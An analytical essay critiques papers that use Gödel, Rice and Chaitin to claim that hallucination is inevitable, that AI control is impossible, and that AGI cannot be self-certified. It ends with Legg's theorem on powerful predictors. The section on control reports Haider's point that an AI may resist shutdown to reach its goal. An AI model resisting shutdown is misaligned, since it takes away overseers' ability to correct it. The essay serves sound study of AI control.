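A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no computable language model can avoid this. They imagine a world in which every prompt has exactly one correct output, and they list all the models under consideration and all possible prompts. They then choose the correct outputs by a diagonal construction, so that the correct output for the first prompt differs from the first model's output, the correct output for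 the second prompt differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. A variation makes each model wrong on infinitely many prompts.

The theorem shows that for any list of models, there is a possible set of correct answers on which they all fail. It doesn't show that they fail on the questions people ask. For example, the question "What is the capital of France?" has a fixed answer that a model can learn. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same construction and acknowledges that the argument must assume a standard of truth defined outside the list of models.

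The definition used by Xu and colleagues also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it is the one correct output. When discussing practice, they concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and say that one that answers some unseen questions will hallucinate "in some formal world".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can avoid all errors by always saying "I don't know". A more useful model could answer questions covered by a verified database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would leave many questions unanswered but would not have to make anything up.

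Other papers overlook this possibility or dismiss it. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the prompt "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating", and counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. A model that stays silent or refuses does fail the task, but it has said nothing false. It could also reply, correctly, that nobody can follow this instruction. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) argues that some statements are neither provable nor disprovable, "inevitably leading to hallucinations". But a model doesn't have to assert such statements, any more than a mathematician does.

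Sourav Banerjee and colleagues also appealed to Gödel's theorem in 2024, arguing that no set of training data can be complete. But training data is incomplete because it leaves out facts, as a phone book might leave out numbers, whereas Gödel's theorem is about what a theory can prove. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) is more careful. It compares its results with Gödel's only as a "historical analogy" and says they do not follow from his theorem.

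Infinitely many errors can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only 13 among the first trillion whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem by giving a single standard of correctness on which every language model fails infinitely often, but it also argues that such failures can be a negligible share of what a model says.

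Xu and colleagues' argument about computing time is stronger. A model with limited time can't correctly answer questions that need more time. For example, there are more than 10^15 strings of 50 letters that use only A and B, so no model can list them all in a reasonable time. Xu and colleagues also recognise that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply when a model can draw on outside knowledge, such as a database. They recommend against letting a model make safety-critical decisions automatically without such aids and human control. This is sensible for any model that makes mistakes, whether or not they are inevitable.

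Kalai and colleagues offer a better explanation of why real models hallucinate. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern would let it work out a stranger's birthday. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after its initial training if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is 25% sure of an answer gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing. If the test took away a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose half a point on average. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing how the main tests are scored, and no version of Gödel's theorem prevents this.

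### Does Gödel's theorem make control impossible?

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI will do and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every situation. But safety does not require complete prediction. A lift's designers can make sure that its doors stay closed between floors without being able to predict where it will stop next.

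Haider starts with Gödel's theorem and then considers the order "Disobey this order", which an AI obeys if and only if it disobeys it. Haider compares such orders to Gödel's unprovable sentences and concludes that controlling an AI through explicit commands is flawed.

Comparing the order to Gödel's sentence doesn't work, because Gödel's sentence involves no contradiction. It is true and unprovable if the theory is consistent. The order is also useless, so nobody loses control of anything by not giving it. An AI could be unable to obey that order and still obey "stop when I press this button".

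Haider also uses Löb's theorem to argue that an AI's safety cannot be completely verified. But the Löbian obstacle blocks only one general way of approving a successor and leaves open alternatives such as a proof in a stronger theory or a fixed proof checker.

Haider's other arguments do not depend on these theorems. One is that people disagree about morality, so no list of ethical rules will satisfy everybody. Another is that an AI may resist shutdown if shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal. Haider recommends monitoring AIs while they run, keeping people involved in important decisions, and looking for early signs of harmful behaviour. These are reasonable precautions for any system that nobody has proved safe.

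The example of the disobedient order comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has also made a more careful argument. In 2021 he wrote that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control a general AI. He also noted that computer scientists usually check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. It is fair to demand that companies building a dangerous technology do the same. But neither the lack of a proof that control is possible nor Gödel's theorem shows that control is impossible.

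### Can an agent certify its own generality?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that an agent cannot certify that it is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a performance measure, and limits on time, memory and other resources. It then uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether that agent is an AGI in this sense.

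Rice's theorem is about the class of all possible programs, but Majumdar's agents all stay within a fixed computational budget, so the theorem does not apply to them. An agent that can take only a million steps, for example, can read at most a million symbols of input, so everything it might do could in principle be listed in a finite table.

Even if it did, it would rule out only a procedure that is right about every agent. Majumdar's formal result is limited to this, but the discussion extends it to the claim that AGI "cannot be internally self-certified by an agent subject to finite resources". An agent that cannot judge all other agents might still have a proof about itself, or strong evidence from tests.

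Majumdar also shows that if the frequency of each task in a finite set can vary, an agent's lowest possible average score is its score on its worst task. An agent that averages 95% on a mixture of tasks could average 0% for a user who needs only the one task it always fails. Anyone who claims that an AI is general should therefore say which tasks they mean and how common each one is.

### Powerful predictors that nobody can prove powerful

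Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, applies Chaitin's method to AI without any of these mistakes. He considers predictors, which are programs that guess each bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the bits before it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops guessing wrong, and it is "n-powerful" if it learns every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate.

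Such predictors exist for every n. Only finitely many programs have at most n bits, and some number h of them generate infinite sequences. Legg builds h into the predictor. To predict the next bit, it runs all the programs side by side until h of them have produced enough bits, then follows one that agrees with the sequence so far. Eventually, only the h programs that keep producing bits matter, and the predictor settles on a correct one. But no program can calculate h for every n, so the proof shows that a suitable predictor exists without giving a general way to find it.

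Legg then proves that powerful predictors must be complex. For any predictor p, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what p predicts. A program can generate this sequence with little more than a copy of p, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. If p were much simpler than n bits, an n-powerful predictor would have to learn this sequence, but p gets every bit of it wrong. An n-powerful predictor must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

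So if a theory such as PA could prove that a particular predictor is n-powerful, it could also prove that the predictor's complexity is at least about n. Chaitin's theorem rules this out for large n, so beyond some value of n the theory can't prove that any particular predictor is n-powerful, although such predictors exist. Legg estimates this value at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of theory and programming language.

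Legg proves that having the property in question requires high complexity. Vassilev's and Hasan's papers lack this step, and a prompt can be forbidden, or a decision compliant, without being complex.

Legg concludes that at some point the development of very general predictors must rely mainly on experiment. The same applies to agents that learn from rewards, because they must predict which actions will pay off. One can always add "p is n-powerful" to a theory as an axiom, but then the theory's description includes p, and people need some other reason to believe the axiom.

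However, the result covers only n-powerful predictors, which have to learn even sequences that take an extremely long time to generate. Legg also describes a single, simple predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the kth bit in fewer than 2^k steps. That includes any sequence a real computer could generate for long. This predictor is far too slow to use, since predicting the 51st bit would take about 5 × 10^30 steps. But people can prove what it learns, and they can try to do the same for faster predictors that learn fewer sequences.
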